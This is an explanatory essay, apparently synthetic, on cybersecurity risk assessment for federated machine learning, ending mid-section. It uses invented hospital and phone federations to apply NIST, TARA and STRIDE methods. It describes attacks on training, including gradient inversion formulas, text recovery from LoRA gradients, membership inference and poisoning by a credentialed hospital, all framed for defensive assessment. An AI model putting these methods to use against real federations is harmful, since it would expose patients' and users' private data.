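# Threat Analysis and Cybersecurity Risk Assessment for Federated and Distributed Machine Learning

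## How federated training works and what a risk assessment does

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold. Each party, called a client, keeps its data, trains a copy of the model on it, and sends only the resulting change, called an update, to a server. The server, called the coordinator, combines the updates into a new version of the model. Distributed machine learning is the broader category of any training split across several machines, even if one company owns them all.

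*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) credits the term "federated learning" to Brendan McMahan and colleagues, who introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). McMahan's group had mobile phones in mind, because the words people type and the photos they take would make good training data but are often too private or too large to collect. Google later used the method in its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple used it in its QuickType keyboard. Organisations that are not allowed to pool their records also use it. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that three US nuclear-security laboratories now train language models together on proprietary data that stay at each site.

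Cybersecurity risk assessment is older than federated training and is not specific to machine learning. An assessor works out what could go wrong with a computer system, how likely that is and how much harm it would do, so that someone can decide whether to run the system as it is, change it or not use it.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent and colleagues divide into five steps. The coordinator first selects clients. If the clients are phones, it usually samples only from those that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that their owners don't notice the training. It then sends the selected clients the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data. The coordinator collects and combines the results, and it may stop waiting for slow clients once enough have reported. Finally, it applies the combined change to the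 shared model, which is used to start the next round. Training across phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

The coordinator and the client must trust each other, because the coordinator accepts numbers that the client computed and the client runs code written by others.

The formula by which the coordinator combines updates is the aggregation rule. The usual choice is a weighted average, in which a client with more data counts for more:

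$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n_{S_t} = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here, $w_t$ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, at the start of round $t$. $S_t$ is the set of clients that take part in the round. If the federation has $K$ clients and the coordinator samples a fraction $C$ of them, $S_t$ contains $C \cdot K$ clients. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, $n_{S_t}$ is the total over the clients in $S_t$, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model client $k$ gets by training $w_t$ on its own data. The pseudo-code in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* sums over all $K$ clients and divides by all the examples in the federation. The formula above uses only the clients in $S_t$, because only they have trained and their averaging weights need to add up to one.

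Because the weights add up to one, the same rule also takes this form:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is client $k$'s update. This version is more useful to an assessor because it shows that one client's contribution to the model is its weight times its update. The formula does not limit the size of $\Delta_k$. The weight can also be vulnerable, because the coordinator never sees the data and must rely on the client to report $n_k$ truthfully unless the federation fixes the weights in advance.

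Each client trains by ordinary gradient descent. It splits its examples into batches of size $B$, and for each batch $b$ it computes $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. It goes through its data $E$ times. With 600 examples, $B = 10$ and $E = 5$, a client takes 300 steps before it reports anything.

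McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps per round because communication was the bottleneck. They trained a small image network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. When the images were shuffled across clients, the model needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with one gradient step per client per round, but only 20 rounds with 300 steps. When the images were sorted so that most clients had examples of only two digits, it needed 483 rounds with one step and 229 with 300. Taking five steps per round, each computed on a client's full dataset, required 1,000 rounds on the sorted data, about twice as many as taking one.

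Both results matter for security, although the experiment did not study it. The coordinator receives only the result of the 300 steps, not the steps themselves. Honest clients with different data also pull the model in different directions, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack.

### Kinds of federation, and two worked examples

A cross-device federation consists of very many small devices, such as phones, only a fraction of which are available at any moment. A cross-silo federation consists of a few organisations, typically between two and a hundred, which are almost always reachable. Coordinator-free training has no server, so clients exchange model parameters directly with a few neighbours until the values converge across clients.

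Whether the coordinator can identify clients probably matters more to an assessor than the size of the federation, which is the more obvious difference between cross-silo and cross-device training. In a cross-silo federation, the coordinator can address each client by name, and the same clients can return round after round. In the cross-device setting, as Avent and colleagues describe it, the coordinator uses no client identifiers and can expect most clients to take part only once in a training task. It can also expect 5% or more of the participants in a round to drop out because of low batteries or failed connections.

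Two invented federations, one of each kind, serve as worked examples throughout.

In Federation A, ten hospitals train a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, so that a radiologist reads the most urgent first. An outside company hosts the coordinator, which no hospital controls. All ten hospitals take part in every round. They have agreed on equal weights, so the fraction $n_k / n_{S_t}$ is 1/10 for each hospital, however many X-rays it holds.

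In Federation B, one million phones train a keyboard model that suggests the next word. The coordinator samples 1,000 phones per round, so $C$ is 0.001. These numbers are modest. Avent and colleagues give a typical range of one million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 selected per round.

| | Federation A | Federation B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 10 hospitals | 1,000,000 phones |
| Model | X-ray triage | Keyboard suggestions |
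| Clients in each round | 10 | 1,000 |
| Weight of one client in a round | 1/10 | 1/1,000, if the phones hold equal amounts of data |
| Rounds joined by one client, out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 on average |
| Average share of one client in the whole training | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The last two rows assume that the coordinator of Federation B selects phones uniformly at random. A given phone then has about a 63% chance ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$) of taking part at least once in 1,000 rounds. Real sampling is less even, because a phone that spends every night charging on good wi-fi is selected more often. An owner can deliberately keep a phone in those conditions to raise its chance of selection.

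One hospital thus has, on average, 100,000 times the share of one phone, but there are only ten hospitals, and everybody knows who they are.

### What a risk assessment does

The terms below mostly follow the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for federal agencies and also offers to other organisations.

An asset is anything whose loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause harm. Confidentiality means only authorized people can read it, integrity means nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means it is there when someone needs it. In Federation A, the trained triage model is an asset, and its integrity matters a great deal because a radiologist relies on the order it puts the X-rays in.

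A threat is a circumstance or event that could do such harm. NIST separates the threat source from the threat event because different sources can cause the same event. For example, a malicious administrator, a power failure and a denial-of-service attack can each take a server offline. If an intruder gains control of the training machine at one hospital and sends updates that teach the model to rank collapsed lungs as routine, the intruder is the source and the false updates are the event.

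A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. Here, the vulnerability is that the coordinator averages any update from a hospital with valid credentials. NIST also looks for nontechnical vulnerabilities in governance and in relationships with outside parties, which is useful for a federation, where nearly every relationship is with an outside party.

To assess likelihood, the assessor estimates how likely it is that someone will attempt the attack, then how likely an attempt is to cause harm, and then combines the two. For deliberate attacks, the first estimate depends on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. Each estimate needs a time frame, such as the coming year. For example, a hypothetical 5% chance of an attempt within the year and a 40% chance that an attempt causes harm would give an overall likelihood of 2%. When a defender adds a control, adversaries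 may respond by waiting, bringing more resources, changing their method or picking an easier target, which NIST calls threat shifting. A likelihood estimate that assumes adversaries won't adapt will therefore tend to overstate how much the control reduces risk.

Impact is the magnitude of the harm, and NIST counts harm to anyone with a stake in the system, including partner organisations. For Federation A, the stakeholders are the patient whose X-ray is in the queue, the hospital with the compromised machine, and the nine other hospitals that receive the same model.

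Risk is a function of likelihood and impact. NIST lets each organisation choose the function, and that choice affects the assessed risk more than it appears to.

The organisation then decides how to treat the risk, a step NIST calls risk response. It can avoid, reduce, share, transfer or accept the risk. A hospital could avoid it by leaving Federation A, but would give up the shared model. The coordinator could reduce it by capping the size of any single update, but a patient intruder could still send many small updates that stay under the cap. The risk that remains after the controls are in place is the residual risk, and someone has to accept it. In a US federal agency, an authorising official decides whether a system may operate with its residual risk.

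### The order of the steps

A risk assessment is one step in a longer cycle. The organisation first frames the risk by settling its assumptions and how much risk it will tolerate. It then assesses the risk, responds to it and monitors what happens. The assessment commonly starts with defining the system's boundary and listing its assets. The assessors then identify threats and the weaknesses they could exploit, estimate likelihood and impact, and combine the two.

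An assessor can also begin with the attackers or with known weaknesses. NIST warns that the starting point can bias the result and leave some risks unidentified, and it suggests a second pass from a different starting point. For example, an assessor who began with Federation A's list of assets might go through the list again from the position of a dishonest employee at the hosting company.

A threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA, is a fixed sequence of such steps that the car industry uses under the standard ISO/SAE 21434. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, set out how it runs. The analyst first defines the item under study: its boundary, its functions, its preliminary architecture and the security assumptions that the analysis will rely on. Six activities follow:

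1. Identify the assets and the damage that would follow if each lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability.
2. Identify the threat scenarios that could cause that damage.
3. Rate the impact of the damage on safety, finances, operation and privacy.
4. Work out the attack paths, the chains of actions that would bring a threat scenario about.
5. Rate how feasible each attack path is.
6. Determine the risk value.

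Their example is a car's brakes. The asset is the data sent to the brake controller, the property at stake is integrity, and the damage is a collision after the car brakes fully at high speed for no reason. The threat scenario is that someone forges the messages. In the fifth activity, the analyst rates how much effort an attack would take and uses this rating, called attack feasibility, in place of probability. This is useful for federated learning because hardly anyone has data on how often federations are attacked.

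STRIDE is a checklist for finding threats. For each part of a system, the analyst asks whether someone could spoof an identity, tamper with data, repudiate an action, disclose information, deny service or elevate their privileges.

Both methods produce estimates. NIST cautions that risk assessments "are often not precise instruments of measurement" and that their results depend on the data, the method and the skill of the people involved. An assessment is also valid only for a limited time, because systems and threats change. These cautions apply equally to office networks and federations.

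### What changes when others hold the data

The standard steps work fairly well for training in a single data centre. Every machine can read the same data store, so an engineer who doubts one machine's result can recompute it on another. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, note that conventional distributed training often stays within a single administrative domain. Federated learning commonly involves clients that are only partly trusted, that come and go, and whose data differ. They conclude that the central security issue is where trust boundaries arise and what information crosses them. A trust boundary is a line across which data or commands pass between parties that do not control each other.

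Where an assessor draws trust boundaries affects which attacks the assessment covers. The healthcare case study in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) shows the usual practice. Its analysts drew eight trust boundaries, treated every flow across a boundary as a possible attack path, and assumed that flows within a boundary were secure because the parts trusted one another. This assumption keeps the work manageable and is reasonable when one organisation runs everything inside the boundary. But an assessor who drew a single boundary around Federation A would miss the intruder at the tenth hospital, who has valid credentials and sends updates in the proper format.

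"Federation reduces data movement but not risk," Kotevska and colleagues write. Updates and finished models can still reveal something about the training data. In the deployment across the three nuclear-security laboratories, only model weights pass between sites, but the teams still treat those weights as a residual risk that they have to manage through controls and release reviews. Kotevska and colleagues recommend a chain of evidence: a threat model that names the attacks, a reason for each control that refers back to the threat model, and a check before anyone releases the model, its metrics or its outputs.

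The standard steps therefore still apply in part. The hospitals in Federation A are identifiable, can sign contracts and can let an auditor in, but the coordinator cannot look at their X-rays or repeat their training to check whether they computed an update honestly. In Federation B, the coordinator cannot inspect the phones either, and the same phone may never connect twice. Neither federation automatically has an authorising official whose decision binds every client.

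Standard risk assessment assumes that the assessor can list what needs protecting, can tell insiders from attackers, has some basis for judging how likely an attack is, and answers to an organisation that owns the risk. Which of these assumptions fail when other parties hold the data and run the computation, and what can an assessor use instead?

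## What there is to protect when the data stays where it is

An asset register lists what an assessor wants to protect. The list is short for a company that trains a model in its own data centre. Its main entry is one dataset with one owner, and the same company usually owns the rest: the training code, the trained model, the test data and the access keys. Training also produces gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters computed from each batch of examples. Few registers mention them, because the machines overwrite them within moments and no outsider sees them.

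A federation has no central dataset to list as an asset, but many more items pass between organisations. Over 1,000 rounds, the ten hospitals of Federation A send the hosting company 10,000 updates, and each hospital receives 1,000 new versions of the model. The phones of Federation B send a million updates over the same number of rounds. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022) describes what each party can see. A client sees its own data, the training procedure and every version of the model it receives. The coordinator sees each client's model weights and runs the aggregation. An outsider may be able to intercept the traffic or query the model.

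Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) analysed centralised, distributed and federated training in *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* and concluded that none was more secure overall. Each trades off security, privacy and performance differently.

### An asset register for a federation

| Asset | If it leaks | If someone alters it | If it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
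| Local data | Outsiders see X-rays or typed messages | An honest client computes a misleading update | The model learns nothing from that client |
| Update in transit | An eavesdropper can search it for training data | A false correction enters the average | The round stalls or goes ahead without the client |
| Stored update | An intruder can search it years later | An investigator blames the wrong client | Nobody can repeat the aggregation |
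| Global model at each round | A rival gets the model, and two versions together expose the combined update | Every client trains from a corrupted start | Training stops |
| Aggregation weights | Others learn how much data each client holds | One client counts for more than its share | The coordinator cannot compute the average |
| Client selection | Others learn who took part and when | An attacker fills a round with its own clients | No round can start |
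| Identities and keys | An intruder can send updates as a hospital | The coordinator trusts an impostor's key | A genuine client cannot connect |
| Evaluation data | Clients can train on the test and inflate the score | A damaged model passes | Nobody can tell whether the model works |
| Logs | Readers learn training details, perhaps whole updates | An attacker hides their tracks | Nobody can trace a bad round |

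How much a row matters depends on the federation. The hospitals have agreed on equal aggregation weights, so the weights are not secret. In Federation B, the number of examples on a phone shows roughly how much its owner types. This number needs integrity as well as confidentiality, because a phone that falsely claimed 1,000 times as many examples as each of the other 999 in its round would get about half of the total weight.

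Evaluation data is a simple entry in a central register because the company sets aside part of its dataset. The coordinator of Federation A has no X-rays. It can buy or borrow a small test set, which may not represent the hospitals' patients, or ask each hospital to test the model and report a score, which the coordinator then has to trust.

An investigator needs logs of the individual updates from every round to find out which hospital damaged the model, but these are the same records an attacker needs to learn about patients.

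### How STRIDE-AI handles updates

An analyst could also derive the register using STRIDE-AI, which adapts the STRIDE checklist to machine learning. Mauri and Damiani introduced it in *STRIDE-AI* (2021) and extended it in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). For each asset, the analyst asks what it should do, what it must not do and how it could fail. Each failure violates at least one of six properties, each matched to a STRIDE threat: authenticity (spoofing), integrity (tampering), non-repudiation (repudiation), confidentiality (information disclosure), availability (denial of service) and authorisation (elevation of privilege).

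In one case study, solar power stations send readings to a model that predicts equipment failures. The training data needs integrity and authenticity, so the analyst looks for tampering and spoofing. Devices at the power stations sign each reading, which rules out injected readings. But the energy company adds the labels afterwards, so the signatures don't stop someone from flipping a label.

The tables in the 2022 version have no row for an update. An analyst would have to use the closest row, and every candidate omits something important.

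| Nearest row | Properties it lists | Important omission |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Authenticity, integrity | Confidentiality |
| Model parameters | Confidentiality, availability, authorisation | Integrity |
| Trained model | Integrity, availability | Confidentiality |

The 2021 case study adds to the confusion, because it assigns integrity and non-repudiation to model parameters but not confidentiality.

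Two of the definitions also fit updates badly. Mauri and Damiani define integrity as protection against changes by "unauthorized third parties". A hospital that sends a false update is an authorised party, so it hasn't violated integrity under this definition. Their general definition of confidentiality concerns what a model's predictions reveal, but an update can leak information before anyone uses the model.

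The same questions apply to a client's update. An update should carry what the model can learn from the client's data, but it must not reveal the data itself. It can fail if the client computes it from false data, if an impostor or an unselected client sends it, if it never arrives, or if the sender later denies sending it. An update therefore needs all six properties. In Mauri and Damiani's tables, a deployed model is the only asset that needs all six.

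### What an update reveals

Confidentiality is the least obvious of the six, since an update is only a list of numbers. In the simplest case, an attacker can recover the training data from it by division. Suppose the first layer of a network computes $y = Wx + b$ from an image $x$, and let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to output $i$ of that layer. The gradient for row $i$ of $W$ is $gx$, and the gradient for $b_i$ is $g$. Dividing $gx$ by $g$ gives the exact image. With two images in the batch, the division gives a mixture:

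$$\frac{\nabla_{W_i}\ell}{\nabla_{b_i}\ell} = \frac{g_1 x_1 + g_2 x_2}{g_1 + g_2}$$

If $g_1$ is 0.2 and $g_2$ is 0.6, the result is a blend of one quarter of the first image and three quarters of the second. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a malicious coordinator can redesign the model so that each output responds to a single image. Such attacks work well, but a client can detect the change by inspecting the model it receives.

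An honest-but-curious coordinator, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees, has to search instead. It starts with random noise $x$, computes the gradient that $x$ would have produced, and adjusts $x$ until that gradient matches the one the client sent:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; D\big(\nabla \ell(x),\, \nabla \ell(x^{*})\big) + \lambda\,\omega(x)$$

Here $x^{*}$ is the client's real example, $D$ measures the distance between the gradients, and $\omega$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises results that don't look like natural images.

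Reconstruction gets harder as the client's training becomes more realistic. Guo and colleagues derived a limit on the reconstruction error in which one term grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. Going from one image to 64 multiplies that term by 8, and going from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224 multiplies it by 7. The proof assumes that the function being minimized has a single lowest point, which is rarely true of neural networks, but their experiments were consistent with the result. The attack was also weaker against larger networks, well-trained models, batches with many images of the same class, and clients that ran several training steps before sending anything.

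*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on five modern image networks at 224 × 224 pixels, under conditions that favoured the attacker, including a batch of one image and knowledge of its label. Only one network, Swin-T, yielded a partly recognisable picture. Small design choices made a large difference. One version of ResNet-18, a common image network, leaked recognisable images, but another version of the same size with its operations in a different order did not.

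This is only partly reassuring for Federation A, because Valadi and colleagues excluded attackers who have a learned prior, a model of what the client's images usually look like. The hosting company could train one on public chest X-rays. However, a prior may fill in a plausible chest instead of the patient's own. In a related test, Valadi and colleagues started the search from copies of the true image mixed with random noise, and for three of the five networks the result got steadily worse as the share of noise rose. This suggests that an attacker with a good prior may learn little from the update itself, although the experiment did not use X-rays.

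Text seems easier to recover than photographs. *MineGrad* (2026) simulated 100 users who fine-tuned language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The server recovered the text almost perfectly from each user's gradient, though less well as the text got longer. *SOMP* (2026) recovered text from gradients that mixed many samples, and it improved most on earlier attacks with larger batches and longer sequences. A phone in Federation B may take many training steps before it sends anything, which makes recovery harder, but an assessor shouldn't assume that typed messages are as safe as photographs.

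Researchers disagree about how much weight failed attacks should get. Wainakh, Zimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited*, reviewed 48 papers on all kinds of attacks and found an unrealistic assumption or an evaluation flaw in every one. Some attacks worked only at a batch size of one. But *TIGER* (2026) warns that when existing attacks fail under realistic conditions, the failure may understate the risk. Some evidence supports this. Valadi and colleagues found that one of their own attacks failed with ordinary numerical precision but succeeded with double precision. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) improved an earlier attack on LoRA updates from image models. At a batch size of four, the structural similarity between the reconstructed and real images rose from 0.126 to 0.628, where 1 means identical. The gains were smaller at batch sizes of 16 and 32.

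A failed attack shows only that one method failed on one configuration of data type, model, batch size and number of local steps. The register should record that configuration so that someone can repeat the test when a better attack appears.

### Why every version of the model is confidential

An attacker doesn't have to be the coordinator. In Federation A, hospital $j$ knows its own update and receives the model before and after each round. With equal weights, it can work out the sum of the other nine updates:

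$$\sum_{k \neq j} \Delta_k = 10\,(w_{t+1} - w_t) - \Delta_j$$

Until recently, the sum of clients' updates was of limited use to an attacker who wanted text, because most attacks needed each client's separate gradient. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack in which an honest-but-curious client reconstructs other clients' text from the aggregated updates. Secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to show the coordinator only this sum, would not prevent the attack, because clients still receive a model that contains the sum.

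In a federation of two, the same subtraction leaves only the other party's update. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained models to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish data-protection authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information and that reconstructing one participant's private information could be possible, though difficult. The project was not renewed. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning where the parties assess the specific risks.

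A phone in Federation B is in a weaker position. It usually joins only one round, so it may never see two consecutive versions of the model, and even if it did, the sum would contain 999 other updates.

### Membership and property inference

An attacker can learn something sensitive without reconstructing any training data. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was used in training. It works because a model usually has a lower loss on examples it has trained on. The harm depends on what membership implies. For Federation A, membership implies that a person had a chest X-ray at one of ten hospitals. If the hospitals trained only on cancer patients, it would imply a cancer diagnosis.

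*Find a Scapegoat* (2025) tested several such attacks on Texas100, a collection of hospital discharge records. With the records spread evenly across clients, a passive attacker was right 64% of the time, and one who also tampered with training was right 90% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if members and non-members were equally common.

A client's exposure also depends on how many rounds it joins. *United We Defend* (2026) evaluated seven attacks that track a record through training, some run by the server and some by clients. One of them, FedMIA, uses other clients' updates to estimate how a record would look in each round if the target had not trained on it, then compares the target's actual updates with that estimate across all of training. The coordinator can make this comparison 1,000 times for a hospital in Federation A, but once on average for a phone in Federation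 B.

Property inference reveals a fact about a client's whole dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have tuberculosis. The attacker can train copies of the model on data with and without the property, then train a classifier to distinguish the resulting updates. The hospital may want to keep this fact from a competitor or an insurer even if no patient can be identified.

### What differential privacy guarantees, and what it costs

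Mauri and Damiani give a stricter definition of confidentiality for training data. Someone who observes the model should learn no more about a record than they would have learned if a random record had replaced it. Differential privacy turns this idea into a measurable guarantee. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

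$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the record barely affects what anyone can observe, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, including those nobody has invented yet.

Differential privacy also limits membership inference directly. If an attacker wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members, they can correctly identify at most $e^{\varepsilon} \times 1\%$ of members, ignoring $\delta$. That limit is 2.7% with $\varepsilon = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 5$ the formula gives 148%, which is no limit at all because it exceeds 100%.

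A claim that training is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of $\varepsilon$. In *Find a Scapegoat*, the passive attack was right 65% of the time against a federation that used differential privacy, about the same as without it. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports on a NIST genomics red-team challenge. The noise weakened each sign of membership, but a classifier that combined several signs still found some leakage when $\varepsilon$ was large. The evidence is thin because the evaluation with known answers covered one client with 116 records, 13 of them members.

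The price is noise, which usually lowers accuracy. To protect a client's entire contribution, the coordinator first applies norm clipping: it scales down any update longer than a fixed limit $S$. It then adds random noise with standard deviation $zS$ to every parameter of the sum, where $z$ sets the strength of the protection, and divides by the number of clients $m$. For a model with $d$ parameters, the noise in the average has a length of about

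$$\frac{zS\sqrt{d}}{m}$$

The average of the clipped updates has length at most $S$. With a million parameters and $z = 1$, the noise has length $100S$ in Federation A, where $m$ is 10, and $S$ in Federation B, where $m$ is 1,000. Noise from different rounds partly cancels out, so after 1,000 rounds it adds up to about $3{,}160S$ for the hospitals and $32S$ for the phones, while the useful updates add up to at most $1{,}000S$. Length alone doesn't determine accuracy, but ten hospitals can't hide one hospital's whole contribution this way and still expect a good model. Each further round also weakens the privacy guarantee.

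The hospitals could instead protect individual patients by each adding noise during their own training. This reduces accuracy less when a hospital has many X-rays per batch. But a guarantee for one X-ray is weaker for a patient with five, whose effective $\varepsilon$ can be five times as large. This protection also does little against property inference, since removing one patient hardly changes the share of patients with tuberculosis.

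Where the noise is added matters for the register. If the coordinator adds it, the updates reach the hosting company unprotected and are as sensitive there as they would be without noise.

### Why an update has no single owner or value

Each hospital's update in Federation A is confidential because it may reveal something about that hospital's patients. The hosting company receives the same update as untrusted input. After aggregation, the update is part of a model that all ten hospitals use. A conventional asset register lists the update once, with one owner and one value, so it doesn't capture these different roles.

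Suppose the assessor asks each party to rate from 1 to 5 how much it would suffer if the update lost each property. The scores below are invented.

| Party | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that sent it | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Hosting company | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.7 |
| The other nine hospitals | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.7 |

The sender wants to keep the update private, but the other nine participants want it checked. The averages don't show this conflict because they give the update medium value for everyone. Naming one owner doesn't resolve it. If the sender owns the update, it has good reason to pay for encryption but little reason to pay for checks on its own honesty. If the hosting company owns it, the company may keep every update for its investigations and leave the sender's patients exposed.

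An update's value also changes over time, differently for each security property. Its availability matters until the round closes, while its confidentiality matters for as long as disclosure could harm the patients, which may be decades. Deleting the stored copy protects confidentiality but doesn't undo the update's effect on the model, because every later round started from a model that included the update.

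A better register has a separate entry for each combination of asset, property and affected party, and records who holds a copy and for how long. This update then has nine entries instead of one. The assessor can set aside the six that score 1 or 2, which leaves three entries, covering confidentiality for the sender and integrity for the hosting company and for the other nine hospitals.

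## Where the trust boundaries run

A hospital's update goes to the hosting company and, once averaged, to the nine other hospitals. At each handover, the recipient relies on work it did not do. Assessors mark these handovers as trust boundaries on a data-flow diagram, which shows where data enters a system, which programs process it and where it ends up.

### What counts as a trust boundary

A line counts as a trust boundary only if data or commands cross it and neither side controls the other. Two departments of one hospital may exchange data without a trust boundary between them if the same administrators control both. There is also no trust boundary between two hospitals that exchange nothing.

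Analysts also use the term in other ways. *Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020) found three meanings in use: a change in the level of privilege, a limit on where an attacker can reach, and a group of machines on the same network. These meanings can conflict. If an intruder controls the training machine at the tenth hospital, a boundary drawn around the hospital still describes its network correctly, but it is wrong as a claim that no attacker is inside. *Threat Models over Space and Time* (2023) uses the term in this riskier sense, to mean the parts of a system that the analyst assumes are free from interference.

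Adam Shostack, who co-wrote Microsoft's article on STRIDE, proposed another meaning in *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, where he wrote that a boundary separates parties with some control. He has since dropped the word "trust" because it confused learners. In *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, on the same blog, he writes that people use "boundary" for a location, the policy that applies there and the system that enforces it. In Federation A, the location is the entrance to the hosting company's network, and the enforcing system is the software that checks the hospitals' certificates. The policy lets each of the ten hospitals send one update per round, but it doesn't cover whether the update is honest.

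### Federation A as a data-flow diagram

The Microsoft article *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, uses five main symbols: a circle for a process, two parallel lines for a data store, an arrow for a data flow, a rectangle for an outside person or system, and a dotted line for a trust boundary.

Their example is a company that collects sales figures from its salespeople's laptops. They first drew the programs on both the laptops and the server, then replaced everything on the laptops with rectangles, because an attacker who controls a laptop doesn't have to use the company's software. They add that a complete model needs another diagram from the laptop's side, with the server as a rectangle. Federation A therefore needs a diagram for the hosting company and one for each hospital.

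The hosting company's diagram shows the coordinator as a process in the middle and the ten hospitals as rectangles. Two arrows cross the network between each hospital and the coordinator, one for the update and one for the new model. The coordinator writes to two data stores: a repository of model versions and the logs of each round. Another rectangle represents the software supply chain, the outside suppliers whose code runs at the hosting company and at the hospitals.

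A trust boundary separates each hospital from the hosting company, and another separates the suppliers from everyone who installs their software. The logs need their own boundary if the coordinator's administrators shouldn't be able to rewrite them.

Each hospital needs its own rectangle in the diagram. Hernan and colleagues allow an analyst to merge similar elements only when they share a trust boundary, which the hospitals don't, and a single rectangle would hide the possibility that one hospital attacks another through the shared model. Federation B's million phones are too many to draw separately, so the assessor should draw one rectangle for them and label it with the number of phones that a single attacker might control.

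A hospital's own diagram shows its X-ray store and training process, with the hosting company as an external entity (a rectangle). Unlike the hosting company's diagram, it reveals the threat that a training program from outside could read more of the X-ray store than training requires.

### STRIDE applied to each element

Hernan and colleagues assign STRIDE threats by type of element. All six categories apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores. Spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties. The supply chain has five categories in the table below because it combines outside suppliers with the flow that delivers their software.

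| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital site | An outsider sends updates with a stolen certificate | – | A hospital denies sending a damaging update | – | – | – |
| Coordinator | A fake coordinator collects the hospitals' updates | An intruder changes the averaging code so that one hospital counts double | The hosting company denies leaving a hospital out of a round | Staff search single updates for X-rays | Oversized uploads crash the server before the round closes | A file-handling flaw lets a hospital's account run commands on the server |
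| Network | – | Someone alters an update on its way | – | An eavesdropper copies updates | A flood of traffic keeps hospitals out of the round | – |
| Model repository | – | Someone swaps the current model for an altered one | – | A rival copies successive versions | Someone deletes the saved models, so training can't resume | – |
| Software supply chain | An impostor publishes a package under a supplier's name | Someone hides code in the training program before delivery | A supplier denies shipping the faulty version | A software package exposes access keys | A supplier withdraws a library that the hospitals need | – |
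| Logs | – | An administrator erases the record of who sent an update | – | A reader learns which hospitals took part and when | Someone fills the log store, so later rounds leave no record | – |

Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, studied chip makers that jointly train a model on electron-microscope images of their circuits. They trusted neither the server nor the clients, and showed experimentally that an honest-but-curious attacker could recover private images, although larger models and high-resolution images made this harder.

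The six categories work well for threats in which someone uses a false identity, alters data in transit, reads data without permission or stops a service. These threats are familiar from other networked systems, as are their controls: certificates, encryption, signatures and backups.

These threat categories fit the intruder at the tenth hospital poorly. Suppose the intruder relabels X-rays of collapsed lungs as routine and then trains the model as usual. The hospital's certificate is genuine, so there is no spoofing. The update arrives exactly as the hospital sent it, so nobody has tampered with it on the network. The hospital doesn't deny sending it, so there is no repudiation, and it had permission to send it, so there is no elevation of privilege.

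An analyst could still record the threat under one of the six headings. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as data being changed only "in appropriate ways by appropriate people", and a false update fails the first condition even when it comes from an appropriate party. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, liken poisoning that ruins a whole dataset to denial of service by an authenticated user. But these readings help only an analyst who has already thought of the attack. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack similarly doubts that a STRIDE analysis would find attacks that mislead a finished model through small changes to an image, unless the analysts had special training.

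An analyst working from the tenth hospital's own diagram would consider this attack, as tampering with the X-ray store. However, that hospital would have to pay for the fix, while the other nine would suffer much of the harm. If the hospital were dishonest, it wouldn't report the threat.

### The assumption that fails

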